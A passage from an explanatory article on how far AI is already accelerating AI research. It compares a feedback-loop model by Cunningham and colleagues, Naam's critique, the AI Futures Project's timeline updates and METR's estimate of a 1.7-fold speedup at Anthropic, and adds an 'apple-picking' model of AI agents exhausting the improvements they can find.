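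Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures put the loop below the threshold by less than a factor of two. Naam's much larger gap requires weaker inputs. For example, Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the value of an ECI point from research spending. Earlier studies imply that one more point is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes towards running AI gives the increase in total research effort.

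Companies do not publish the share of their research spending that goes to running AI. If it were 10%, each point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort, and the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to reach the required 15%, which matches Naam's range. For each point to add 15%, running AI would have to take up at least half of research spending.

Six weeks later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before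 2028.

Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment. Using METR's 80% estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

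Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI has already done. A loop that needs to be 5–10 times stronger has a strength of 0.1–0.2, which would eventually make progress only 11–25% faster. A 1.7-fold speedup implies a strength of about 0.4 if the pace has settled, and more if it is still rising. Naam wrote before METR published its estimate. METR's measurement is more direct evidence about Anthropic than a calculation with an unknown spending share, but it covers only one company and relies on evidence readers can't see.

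A strength of 0.4 is still below the threshold, so the forecast for 2027 also depends on how fast AI's contribution grows. The group has changed how it estimates this growth. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), relied on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. They moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

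By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they subtract 1 from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. A speedup of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, then 3, 5 and 9. This method made their forecasts only slightly shorter. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop over a past period and do not predict how it will change, though they believe it is rising.

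### Whether the agents run out of improvements

An extrapolation like this fails if AI agents soon exhaust the improvements they can find by themselves. Researchers have often seen agents make quick gains on an algorithm and then stall. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty based their April 2026 "apple-picking" model of AI research on this observation.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements, each of which would make it 1% faster, and today's agents can find 30 of them. The agents might find all 30 in a week and make the algorithm 35% faster. Running them for another month would find no more, but a more capable model might find another 20. Progress would then depend on how quickly new models arrived and how many more improvements each could find, not on how many agents a company ran.

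Comparisons between AI and people therefore need to account for spending. An agent that beats an engineer after a day might fall behind after a month, or might win only because it used far more computing. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure AI's ability to optimise, and applied it to NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers often use to test faster training methods. Cunningham and colleagues say the most informative data would show how much progress on real training problems comes from extra spending on agents, on people or on both together.

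AI's results so far depend on the type of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems. Models' research judgement is also improving. In one Anthropic test, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people 50% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

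At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers there described "signs of life" that it might soon do so. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR had examined.
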